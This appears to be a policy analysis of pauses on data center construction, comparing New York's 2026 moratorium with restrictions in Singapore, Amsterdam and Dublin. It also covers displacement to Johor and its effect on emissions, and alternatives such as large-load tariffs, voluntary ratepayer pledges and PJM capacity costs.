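Local governments usually control zoning, which decides where a site can go and how close it can be to homes. They can use a pause to prepare for negotiations with developers and to write zoning rules for data centers, which many lack because they didn't expect buildings that use as much power as a city. If they do neither, they will face the same developers under the same rules when the pause ends. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) explains what local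 officials can ask for and analyzes eight signed community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises money or services to the host community.

Voters have strongly favored limits, deciding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Those measures came from places where people already cared enough to put the question on a ballot, so polls are a better guide to national opinion. A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three quarters of Americans opposed building data centers in their area, including more than 60% of Republicans. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only one in three approved of the fast pace of construction, according to Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*.

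People who oppose a data center nearby don't necessarily want a statewide pause. They may be glad if another county takes it, just as many people object to living near landfills and prisons that they agree have to be built. Still, the polls explain why governors and legislators of both parties now find it risky to ignore the subject. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called New York a "trendsetter state" and expected others to follow.

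### The case for pausing

Supporters of a pause usually argue first that officials need more information. The New York Public Interest Research Group called it prudent to pause to assess what is at stake, involve the public and work out how to reduce the harm. This is a good argument when a decision is hard to reverse and officials would learn something useful by waiting.

Suppose a campus would be worth $100 million to a county if the local aquifer can supply it, and would cost the county $120 million if the aquifer can't. The county can approve the campus now, or spend a year on a study that settles the question and then approve it only if there is enough water. The delay reduces the benefit by 10%.

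| Chance that the aquifer is adequate | Expected value of approving now | Expected value of studying first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $12 million | $54 million |
| 80% | $56 million | $72 million |
| 95% | $89 million | $85.5 million |

If the developer will still be there a year later, studying first is better whenever officials are less than about 92% sure that there is enough water. If they are 60% sure, the county should wait unless it thinks the chance of losing the developer is above 78%. If they are 80% sure, that threshold falls to 22%.

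This calculation supports delaying a doubtful project, which a county can often do by refusing to decide on its application until the study is finished. A moratorium also delays projects that nobody seriously doubts. The best reason to include them is that several projects can share one river or grid. Each of New York's 39 pending sites might look harmless by itself, and officials reviewing one application at a time could approve all of them before anyone added up the demand.

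A state can raise an operator's electricity rates or require cleaner power after a data center opens. Under the New York bill, for example, every data center with a peak load of five megawatts or more, old or new, would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Siting mistakes are harder to undo, because nobody is likely to move a finished campus away from a neighborhood or turn it back into farmland. The argument for pausing to avoid irreversible decisions is therefore strongest for siting and weaker for electricity bills. New York's order delays sites that need a state permit but lets zoning decisions go ahead.

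Another argument is that a town negotiating alone has little bargaining power, because a developer can say the next town will accept less, and the town may never find out whether that is true. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund argued for statewide standards partly because separate municipal rules can shift projects from one place to another. In September, two months into the pause, New York advised towns to ask developers for at least $1 million per megawatt of demand, or $100 million for a 100-megawatt site. The Abilene campus costs about $32 million per megawatt, so the minimum payment would add about 3% to the cost of a similar site.

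Most developers could afford that. But the figure is only a recommendation, so a town that badly wants a project can still accept less. The bill would go further by requiring large new sites to pay for home energy upgrades and local infrastructure. The state could have published its advice without pausing permits, but developers would then have had a reason to sign agreements before it came out.

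### Objections

The Business Council of New York State, in *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, accepts that data centers raise energy and environmental problems, but wants the state to review them without stopping permits. It points out that the Public Service Commission already has a proceeding under way that could do this. The commission opened it in February 2026, five months before the order, so the state did not need a pause to start work. A better argument for the pause is that developers could otherwise get permits while the commission was still deciding, and the eventual rules might not reach them. This matters more for a minimum distance from homes, which usually can't apply to an existing building, than for a new electricity rate, which can apply to existing customers.

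Another objection is that a pause is no substitute for oversight. It doesn't affect data centers that are already running, and when it ends, only the rules that officials wrote in the meantime remain. For this reason, Cole Jermyn, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, supported further work by regulators and said the effect of Hochul's order would depend on it. This seems right, and it's a reason to judge a pause by the rules that follow it. A pause can still be useful, though, because a deadline can force agencies to finish work they would otherwise put off. New York's order has no firm deadline of that kind, but it does put pressure on the state, since developers and construction unions will complain until the study is finished.

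Unions have already complained. Mark McManus, president of a union of plumbers and pipefitters, said the moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". If a project starts a year late, the workers lose a year of wages from it and do the same work later. If the developer leaves, the state loses the jobs altogether. A credible end date makes it more likely that the developer will stay, because it can keep its land and its place in the grid queue if it knows how long it has to hold them.

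A statewide pause also overrides local people who want the project. Hochul had earlier said the issue should be left to municipalities. Under her order, a town can still refuse a data center, but it can't have one that needs a discretionary state permit until the study is over. Supporters can reply that a town's vote doesn't settle costs that fall on customers across the state, as electricity costs often do. This argument is weaker for noise and land use, which mostly affect the town and its neighbors.

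### What a one-year pause can show

A year is long enough to measure how existing data centers operate. Operators publish little about individual sites, and a state that controls permits is well placed to demand more. The New York bill lists useful data to collect, including each site's daily water use, the discounts it gets on electricity, and noise readings at intervals up to half a mile from its boundary. But a year includes only one summer, when demand for water and power peaks. If that summer is mild, the results will make data centers look easier to supply than they are. New York also had only four hyperscale sites operating when the pause began, so it would need evidence from states such as Virginia to say much about very large ones.

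A year is too short to show whether New York's pause lowers electricity bills. Given the usual wait for power, most of the projects held up in July 2026 would not have been using electricity by July 2027 anyway. The exception is where utilities pay for future capacity based on forecasts, because a pause could lower the forecast immediately. A year is also too short to test the new rules, since the bill would give utilities until June 2030 to put separate rates for large data centers fully into effect.

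It will also be hard to tell at first whether developers have left New York or are only waiting. Applications will fall during the pause even if nobody has lost interest, because there's little point in filing one that the state will set aside. Better evidence will come in the year after the pause ends, from whether the developers of the 39 pending sites return under the new rules or have built elsewhere.

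## Pauses in other countries, and whether building moves elsewhere

New York's pause is too recent to show whether developers leave or wait. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin stopped approving most new data centers between 2019 and 2021, long enough ago to see what followed. None of them went back to approving sites freely, and some of the demand they turned away moved elsewhere.

### Singapore

Singapore, a city-state slightly smaller than New York City, had been building data centers for about a decade when the government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing their growth. According to the country's Economic Development Board, data centers were using a lot of land, water and energy and adding to its carbon footprint. The pause stopped new sites, but developers completed some existing projects and expansions, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new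 data centres*. In January 2022 the trade minister said building could resume, but the government would be "more selective".

Since July 2022 Singapore has rationed new data centre capacity through contests, in which the government awards megawatts to the best projects that operators propose. The first contest gave about 80 megawatts to four operators, according to EDB (2023). The second drew more than 20 bids, and four operators won 50 megawatts each, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators*. The winners agreed to get at least half of their power from "green energy" and to do research with local partners. The government will consider within two years whether to hold another contest.

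The two contests total 280 megawatts in the seven years since the pause began, less than a third of what the Abilene campus will have. Singapore had about 70 data centers with just over 1 gigawatt of capacity at the end of 2021, according to Data Centre Magazine (2022). According to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*, 200 megawatts should add 10 to 15% to the market, which implies that Singapore now has 1.3 to 2 gigawatts. If the two counts are comparable, capacity kept growing, probably because developers were still finishing sites the government approved before the pause.

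### Amsterdam and the Dutch rule on hyperscale sites

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers in July 2019 because the sites were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. The stop lasted about a year. Amsterdam then allowed new sites only in certain districts, capped their total power and required a PUE of 1.2 or less. In 2025 the city again refused new sites, except for projects already under way, because the grid lacked capacity.

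In February 2022, after Meta planned a huge campus on farmland at Zeewolde, the Dutch government suspended permits for hyperscale data centers for nine months. It later made the restriction permanent. The rule covers sites of more than 10 hectares that need at least 70 megawatts, except in Eemshaven and Middenmeer, two northern areas that already had such sites. Meta gave up on Zeewolde. A developer can still build a 60-megawatt data center elsewhere in the country if it finds a willing town and a grid connection, so the rule limits the size of each site rather than the total size of all sites.

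Amsterdam has probably lost ground to its rivals since its pause began, when it was a bigger market than Paris. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) compares capacity in five major western European cities. London has 39% of the total, Frankfurt and Paris 18% each, and Dublin 15%. The fifth city is presumably Amsterdam, which is usually grouped with the other four, and it would have the remaining 10%. This doesn't prove that Dutch limits sent projects to France, because France also has plenty of nuclear power to offer.

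### Dublin

In Ireland the scarce resource was grid capacity. About 65 of the country's 70 data centers were in the Dublin area in 2021, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. On November 23 of that year the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to consider where a proposed data center would connect, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand when the grid was under strain, according to a page from the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then told developers that it would not connect new data centers in the Dublin area until at least 2028.

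The regulator had said that a moratorium would be inappropriate and against government policy, but the law firm William Fry describes the effect of the criteria as a "de facto" moratorium.

EirGrid's decision did not affect projects that already had connection agreements. Eight data centers were under construction around Dublin, 30 more had planning approval and seven had applied for it. RTÉ suggested at the time that there might be little or no lull in activity. Figures from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) support that suggestion for electricity use.

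| Year | Electricity used by Irish data centers (GWh) | Growth from the year before | Share of Irish electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centers' consumption nearly doubled in the four years after the restriction, while everyone else's rose by about 3%. Growth in data centers' consumption did slow, but it may have been slowing for other reasons too. EirGrid has already signed contracts with data centers for 2 gigawatts, mostly around Dublin, according to its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026). Their 2025 consumption is equivalent to a steady draw of about 0.9 gigawatts, so they could roughly double their use again without new contracts.

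In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 criteria. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, to match its maximum demand. It must also get at least 80% of its yearly electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland, though it has six years to reach that level.

The new rules have not reopened Dublin to new data centers. EirGrid still calls the area fully constrained, partly because of the generators that the rules require. When a fault occurs, every connected generator feeds current into it, and in Dublin that current is already close to the limit that circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid thinks Galway, Limerick and Cork could take 150 to 300 megawatts between them, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers are interested in building another 6 gigawatts. The restriction, which was supposed to last until at least 2028, therefore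 has no clear end. In June 2026 the Irish parliament debated a formal moratorium, and the energy minister argued that data centers were good for the country (Matthews, 2026, *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland*).

Some developers stayed in Ireland and turned to the gas network instead. Business Post's *Cabinet row sparked by surge in data centre gas requests* reported that the halt to electricity connections was leading them to plan their own gas power plants. By June 2025, 11 data centers had contracts to connect to the gas network and 15 more were waiting, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). More recently, Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules* reported that 17 planned data centers had applied for gas. Their combined peak gas demand could equal that of six 500-megawatt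 power stations, which could supply about 40% of the whole island's peak electricity demand. This is an upper bound because many operators want gas only for backup, but the CRU was concerned enough to propose letting the gas network cut off large new customers when supplies are tight.

### What displacement does to emissions and water

Displacement is construction that a limit blocks in one place and that happens in another. Its effect on emissions depends on two numbers. One is the share of the blocked project that companies rebuild elsewhere (*d*). The other is the carbon intensity of the new grid, meaning its emissions per unit of electricity, divided by that of the old one (*r*). If the rebuilt part needs as much electricity for the same computing as it would have needed at home, then:

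change in emissions = *d* × *r* − 1

Suppose a blocked site would have emitted 100,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, and companies rebuild 80% of its capacity on a grid that is twice as carbon-intensive. The rebuilt part emits 160,000 tonnes (0.8 × 2 × 100,000), so the pause raises emissions by 60%. The next table varies the share rebuilt and the carbon intensity of the new grid relative to the old one.

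| Share rebuilt elsewhere | New grid half as carbon-intensive | Equally carbon-intensive | Twice as carbon-intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −90% | −80% | −60% |
| 50% | −75% | −50% | No change |
| 80% | −60% | −20% | +60% |
| 100% | −50% | No change | +100% |

A pause reduces emissions unless the new grid emits more than 1 ÷ *d* times as much carbon per unit of electricity as the original grid, where *d* is the share of the project that companies rebuild elsewhere. If they rebuild 80% of it, the threshold is 1.25 times.

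Emissions can differ between grids by much more than a factor of two. The 100-megawatt example site emits 225,000 tonnes a year on a gas-heavy grid and 28,000 on a clean one. If a county on the gas-heavy grid blocks it and companies rebuild 80% of it on the clean grid, emissions fall by 90%. If 80% of it moves from the clean grid to the gas-heavy one instead, emissions rise more than sixfold. So people who oppose data centers for the sake of the climate have the least reason to block them in places with clean electricity, unless gas plants there would run more to meet the new demand.

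Water use has to be assessed differently, because using a litre does more harm in a dry place than in a wet one. A data centre with evaporative cooling would add to the strain on Phoenix's supply in a drought, but would use a tiny share of the Columbia River's water. If a pause in Phoenix moved the data centre to Oregon, the move might reduce the harm even if it saved no water overall.

The share rebuilt can also exceed 100%, for example if a city's refusal of 50 megawatts leads a developer to build 200 on cheaper land across the border. For people who want to slow AI, *d* is also the share of the blocked compute that companies get back. If *d* is 80%, a pause removes only a fifth of the compute it blocks, plus whatever is lost while developers start again elsewhere.

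### From Singapore to Johor

The clearest case of displacement is Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Its data center capacity grew from almost zero in 2020 to about 400 megawatts in 2024, nearly 80% of Malaysia's total, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an intergovernmental body that monitors East Asian economies. As of July 2026, developers' plans would raise Johor's capacity eightfold to 7,000 megawatts, which implies that about 875 were already operating. These figures come from the property consultancy JLL, in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The report says Singapore's pause brought Johor $35 billion from companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba.

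Malay Mail (2024) reported that Johor already had 1.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity, but AMRO's figures for the same year reach that total only when they include planned sites. AMRO expects all of Malaysia to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by 2029, so Johor will probably have much less than 7 gigawatts for some time.

A comparison within Malaysia suggests that being close to Singapore mattered a lot. Klang Valley, the area around the capital, has been a data center hub since the 1990s, and it has the same national government and power system as Johor. But in 2024 it had 107 megawatts in 37 data centers, while Johor had 397 megawatts in 12. Johor's new sites are close enough to Singapore to use its undersea cables and call in its engineers.

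But cheap land next to an expensive hub might have attracted developers without any pause. AMRO says Singapore's ban "helped boost" investment in Johor, but it also credits Malaysia's low electricity prices, plentiful water, few natural disasters, and appeal as neutral ground for American and Chinese companies. That last advantage has little to do with Singapore's pause, and it is now at risk. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that new American restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips threaten projects in Malaysia that depend on Chinese customers.

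By a rough calculation, the pause could explain only part of the data center growth in Johor. Singapore built about 1 gigawatt in about a decade, or 100 megawatts a year. At that pace, it would have added about 700 megawatts from 2019 to 2026. Even if all of that had moved to Johor, it would cover most of the 875 megawatts operating there but only a tenth of the 7,000 planned. If Singapore had doubled its pace because of AI, the pause could account for everything now operating in Johor and a fifth of the plans. Singapore could hardly have found the land and power for 7,000 megawatts under any policy.

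The pause therefore probably explains why the boom started early and in Johor much better than it explains the boom's size. The early sites may have attracted later ones by bringing cables, substations and trained workers. Singapore's rationing has also kept pushing companies to build elsewhere. AMRO thinks Singapore's sustainability requirements may be affordable for some smaller operators but less so for the hyperscale companies that Johor wants to attract.

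The move's effect on emissions depends on which power plants serve the new demand. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, while peninsular Malaysia also burns a lot of coal. If Malaysia's mix were half coal and half gas, its carbon intensity would be about 1.7 times Singapore's, and a move that rebuilt 80% of the blocked capacity there would raise emissions by about 35%. But Malaysia is phasing out coal and expects to add 6 to 8 gigawatts of gas plants by 2030. If those plants supplied the data centers, their power would be about as carbon-intensive as Singapore's, and the same move would cut emissions by about 20%.

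### Limits in the host regions

Johor started screening projects in 2024, only a few years after the boom began. A committee of 20 agencies now reviews each project's water and electricity needs before the developer can apply for planning permission. In its first months, the committee rejected 4 of 14 applications from foreign operators. Some of the rejected operators had chosen sites without adequate utilities, which could have strained local water supplies.

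The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reports that Johor went further in November 2025 and stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers, which officials said could use as much as 50 million litres of water a day. The ban may have stopped very little, because tiers in the industry's usual ranking describe how much backup equipment a site has, and large operators normally build to the higher ones. AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres a day. At that rate, a site using 50 million litres would need about 1,200 megawatts, and no basic data center is that large.

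The limit on water supply looks more effective. Johor's 19 operating data centers asked for 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million, or 1.05% of its output, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). Officials told operators who need more for cooling to use a separate supply called Johor Special Water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). If capacity grew eightfold and used water at the same rate, data centers' share of treated water would be about 8%, or about 14% at AMRO's rate. Operators can avoid much of this increase. The Chinese company ZDATA, for example, says its Johor site uses only treated wastewater.

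Residents began protesting against a data center complex in southern Johor in February 2026. Reuters calls the protests the first of their kind in Malaysia. In November, a state official responded to claims that data centers were draining six reservoirs. The official blamed drought and said that all 19 sites get their water from the Johor River.

Malaysia's national government also plans a data center bill, which should reach the cabinet in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). In October 2026 a minister told parliament that states sometimes approve data centers without considering how much water is available (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). By the end of 2024, data centers had applied for more than 11 gigawatts of power, or about 40% of the peninsula's generating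 capacity.

These limits have not stopped the boom. A federal task force has approved 27 projects worth 226 billion ringgit (about $55 billion at Reuters' exchange rate) since February 2025, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). But an analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that interest in Thailand was already growing and that investment might start flowing to other countries in the region, in which case Johor too would be displacing projects.

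If that continues, each new limit should cause less displacement than the last, because fewer good sites without limits will remain. *d* would fall as more governments adopted similar rules, even if they never coordinated. For now, many places still have no limits. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that a few very large customers can affect how a whole grid develops while still being free to choose another jurisdiction.

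### When moving a site counts as success

If a pause moves every blocked data center a few kilometers across a border and prevents none, its success depends on which burdens it was meant to remove.

Noise, land use, strain on the water system and the need for new substations are local burdens, and the place that pauses avoids them wherever the developer goes next. Greenhouse gases do global harm, because a tonne of CO2 warms Singapore equally whichever side of the strait it comes from. Any risk that more capable AI poses to the world is also global. A pause that only moves a site doesn't reduce these global problems, and it increases emissions if the new grid is dirtier.

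Singapore's pause saved land, water and energy, as the country intended. Singapore also wanted to meet its climate commitments. Countries generally count the emissions released on their own territory, so each data center built in Johor instead improves Singapore's record even if total emissions rise. Economists call this carbon leakage. The pause therefore helped Singapore meet its target, but it may not have reduced total emissions.

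Some harms from data centers spread beyond the local area without being global. Under a 1962 agreement, Singapore can take about 1,100 million litres of water a day from the Johor River, which also supplies all 19 of Johor's operating data centers. The data centers' allocation is only about a fiftieth of that amount, but the sites that Singapore turned away now draw on a river it depends on. Air pollution can also cross borders. In Ireland, a data center that switches from the electricity grid to the gas network still competes for gas with the power plants that supply the grid.

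Moving a site can also reduce total harm if the new location is better able to support it. Malaysia had spare generating capacity and little water stress, while Singapore was short of land, water and energy. But the benefit shrinks as more sites are built, and the people harmed may not be those who agreed to host them. Johor's government invited the industry, but some people living beside the new sites protested. A country does nothing wrong by declining to host projects if the host country is free to refuse them, charge for water and get a fair share of the gains. Singapore has a weaker claim to success if Malaysia approved sites without checking whether there was enough water.

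A government that cares about global environmental harm has to address it directly. In Chile, a court required officials to include climate effects when they assessed a data center planned for Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, according to Marciniak. Officials considering a pause elsewhere could apply the same test by assessing where the project would probably go instead and how clean the grid is there.

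## Conditions instead of a pause: tariffs, standards and siting rules

A government can allow data centers on certain conditions. It might require a minimum electricity payment, ban wasteful cooling, or make operators cut their electricity use when the grid is short of power. These conditions target particular harms, so a place that uses them well can keep the project and still protect its river or shield residents from higher bills.

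### Setting a price or limiting a quantity

Officials who want data centers to use less of a resource can charge for it and let companies decide how much to use, or they can limit the amount and let companies find the cheapest way to comply. With perfect knowledge, officials can achieve the same result either way, because for every limit there is a charge that would lead companies to choose that amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens when officials don't know how much it will cost companies to cut back. A charge then fixes the cost of the last unit saved, but officials can't be sure how much companies will save in total, while a limit fixes the total saving but leaves the cost uncertain.

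Suppose a grid operator wants data centers to cut their combined demand by 100 megawatts in the worst hours of the year. It expects each megawatt cut to cost the companies $1,000 a year more than the one before, with the hundredth costing $100,000 a year. This estimate is equally likely to be $20,000 per megawatt too high or too low. If the operator orders a cut of 100 megawatts, it gets 100 in either case. If it instead charges $100,000 a year for each megawatt that companies still use in those hours, they cut 120 megawatts if the estimate was too high and 80 if it was too low.

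Which tool is better depends on how much it matters to get exactly 100 megawatts. The table shows cases in which the hundredth megawatt is also worth $100,000 to the grid, but the value falls at different rates with each further megawatt.

| Fall in value with each further megawatt | Better tool | Average advantage per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Charge | $180,000 |
| $1,000 | Neither | $0 |
| $5,000 | Limit | $800,000 |

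Weitzman's general formula gives these results:

advantage of a charge = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

Here σ² is the variance of the error in the cost estimate, *c* is how steeply the cost of saving rises, and *b* is how steeply the benefit falls. A charge is better when *c* is larger than *b*. It lets companies save more when saving is cheap and less when it is expensive, and missing the target does little harm. A limit is better when missing the target even slightly does great harm. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft.

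Carbon dioxide is the standard case for a charge. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the damage comes from all the gas built up in the atmosphere, and five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of that. Each tonne therefore does about the same harm, and missing a yearly target by a little hardly matters. By contrast, the harm from peak demand on a town's water system or a power grid rises sharply once demand exceeds capacity. A grid with 50 megawatts to spare can take 40 more without trouble, but 60 more may cause blackouts.

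Hot weather strengthens the case for limits on peak use. Weitzman found that a limit's advantage over a charge grows when the cost and the benefit of cutting back are high at the same time. On the hottest afternoons, operators find it hardest to reduce cooling and the grid most needs them to, so an operator that faced only a charge might pay it and not cut back. Charges work better when many companies have different costs of cutting back, because those that can save most cheaply then do most of the saving. Limits with tradable permits have the same advantage.

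Governments can also combine a charge with a ceiling and a floor on quantity. This can do at least as well as a charge or quantity limits alone, because each is a special case of the combination.

In these terms, a moratorium is a limit on new demand set at zero. Weitzman's argument supports a firm limit where supplies are nearly exhausted, as on Dublin's grid. But the limit should equal what the grid or river can still provide, which in most places is more than zero.

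### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff is a set of electricity terms for very large customers. Its main purpose is to protect other customers if a utility builds for a data center that never arrives. Utilities pay for new lines and substations up front and recover the money over decades. If a data center opens at half the promised size or closes after six years, other customers pay the remaining cost through their bills.

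AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, replaced a pause with a tariff of this kind. It had stopped connecting new data centers in 2023 because its grid was short of capacity. By 2025, 50 customers had asked for 30 gigawatts for data centers (Tomich, 2026). The peak demand of all the utility's existing customers has been 8 to 10.5 gigawatts in recent years.

Amazon's data center business, Google and Microsoft backed a settlement with shorter contracts and more flexibility, while AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed a stricter one. In July 2025 the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), adopted the stricter settlement and told AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium. PUCO (2025) said the aim was to protect other customers from the cost of equipment that data centers might leave underused.

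The tariff applies to data centers above 25 megawatts. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026) gives its main terms:

- a 12-year contract with a four-year period in which minimum payments rise
- an exit fee equal to three years of payments
- collateral worth half of the minimum charges, unless the customer meets strict credit standards

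Developers already in the queue had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study of their connection, or they lost their place. The fee was between about $10,000 and $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer that needs less capacity than it signed up for can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of that capacity to someone else.

| Stage | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 |
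| Formal study requests, for 36 sites | 13,023 |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5,642 |

Requests fell by more than 80%, or 24 gigawatts, but most of that drop probably came from inflated requests rather than construction that the tariff stopped. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans) reports the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's view that the utility's figures were inflated from the start. More than half of the capacity disappeared at the first step, which cost a developer at most about $100,000 per site, though developers also knew by then what terms they would have to sign.

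Removing speculative projects from demand forecasts is still useful because utilities use those forecasts to plan power lines. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports critics' complaint that inflated forecasts were raising costs. AEP Ohio says regional planners will now use the lower forecast.

Serious developers can easily afford the terms. Suppose a 100-megawatt customer must pay for at least 85 megawatts at $10 per kilowatt per month. After the early years, when payments are still rising, it owes at least $10.2 million a year, and its exit fee is about $31 million. The site costs $3.2 billion at Abilene's cost per megawatt. A speculator that holds only an option on land could hardly sign such a contract, especially if it had to post about $60 million in collateral. A large technology company with good credit may not have to post any.

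AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, more than twice what it had signed under the new terms by February 2026. Demand for new sites has also continued. In October 2026 the utility's parent company, American Electric Power, said its contracted large loads had risen 22% to 84 gigawatts across all its territories. Most of the increase came from one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio, according to Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*. The project would need about as much power as New York City does at its peak.

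### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The federal government has asked companies to accept similar terms voluntarily. In March 2026 President Donald Trump announced the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) with leading technology companies. The companies commit to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They will negotiate separate electricity rates and pay them whether or not they use the power. They will also hire and train local people, and make their backup generators available when power is scarce.

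In July, utilities, data center developers and governors joined a voluntary pledge on utility bills. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, report that 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed. Trump promised that household bills would fall.

The pledge is not binding, and it sets no deadlines, penalties or reporting duties. Energy market experts doubted that it would protect households, according to Colman, Miller and Long (2026), in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*. A lawyer for a California consumer group complained that signatories were opposing state bills that would force them to do what they had promised. Whether signatories support such bills is a fair test of a voluntary promise, though a company can reasonably support a principle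 and oppose a particular bill.

The commitment to pay for unused power would work like AEP Ohio's tariff if a company signed such a contract with its utility. The commitment on new supply goes further than most tariffs. A company that buys the output of an existing nuclear plant takes that power from other customers, who then need a replacement. The pledge avoids this because it commits companies to new plants or other sources that add to the supply.

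Congress has tried to write part of the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make each state's regulator consider a standard under which large customers pay the full extra cost of serving them, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Regulators would have to begin within a year and finish within two, but they could then reject the standard. The House passed the bill 417 to 3. On September 30, 2026, the Senate voted 57 to 43 in its favor, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a mandatory rule.

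The bill would probably have changed little. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected it to reinforce the existing trend of more states adopting large-load tariffs, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

### Effects on household bills

Tariffs and pledges mostly cover the cost of serving a particular site. In some regions data centers also raise bills through the fees that utilities pay to reserve power plants' capacity. The best-documented case is PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. It sets these fees in auctions for future years, and the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the results.

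| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

Temporary caps kept the last three prices from going higher. The New Jersey report attributes the prices partly to demand and partly to investors' hesitation to build power plants. Investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centers will come, and because PJM keeps considering changes to its market rules.

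Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction to data centers. It also attributes to them $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions, Utility Dive reports. Much of this is for buildings that don't exist yet. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and $6.2 billion of that was for sites that companies might open by 2027 or 2028. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, said the data centers were not paying this cost themselves and that it fell on all of PJM's customers, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*.

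At $325 per megawatt per day, a kilowatt of capacity costs about $119 a year. A household that draws 2.5 kilowatts when the grid peaks would pay about $297 a year if its supplier passed on the full price, compared with $26 at the 2024/25 price. If data centers account for 38% of the $297, they add a little over $9 a month. Actual bills differ by state, utility and customer (Southern Maryland News Net, *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland*, 2026). For example, a utility that owns power plants receives the higher price as well as paying it.

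However, economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. This is probably because new customers helped pay for existing plants and lines, whose cost is largely fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so that each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed costs. If new data centers buy another 2 TWh and total fixed costs stay the same, that falls to about 8.3 cents.

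| Yearly cost of new equipment | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million | 10 cents |
| $400 million | 11.7 cents |

New customers lower everyone's rate if serving them costs less per kilowatt-hour than serving existing customers, and raise it if serving them costs more. Many states had spare capacity in the years the laboratory studied, but PJM no longer does. Its auctions fell about 210 megawatts short of the target reserve for 2026/27 and about 6,520 megawatts short for 2027/28, according to Utility Dive (2026).

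The studies also measure different things. Data centers usually pay a lower rate than homes, so a state's average price can fall when they arrive even if no household pays less. The market monitor compares an auction's cost with what it would have been without data centers, so it leaves out any power plants that high prices attract in later years. Both findings can therefore be correct. Where data center construction is fastest, the next few years will probably look more like PJM than like 2019 to 2024. The consulting firm ICF estimates that growing electricity demand, from data centers and other sources, could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40% by 2030.

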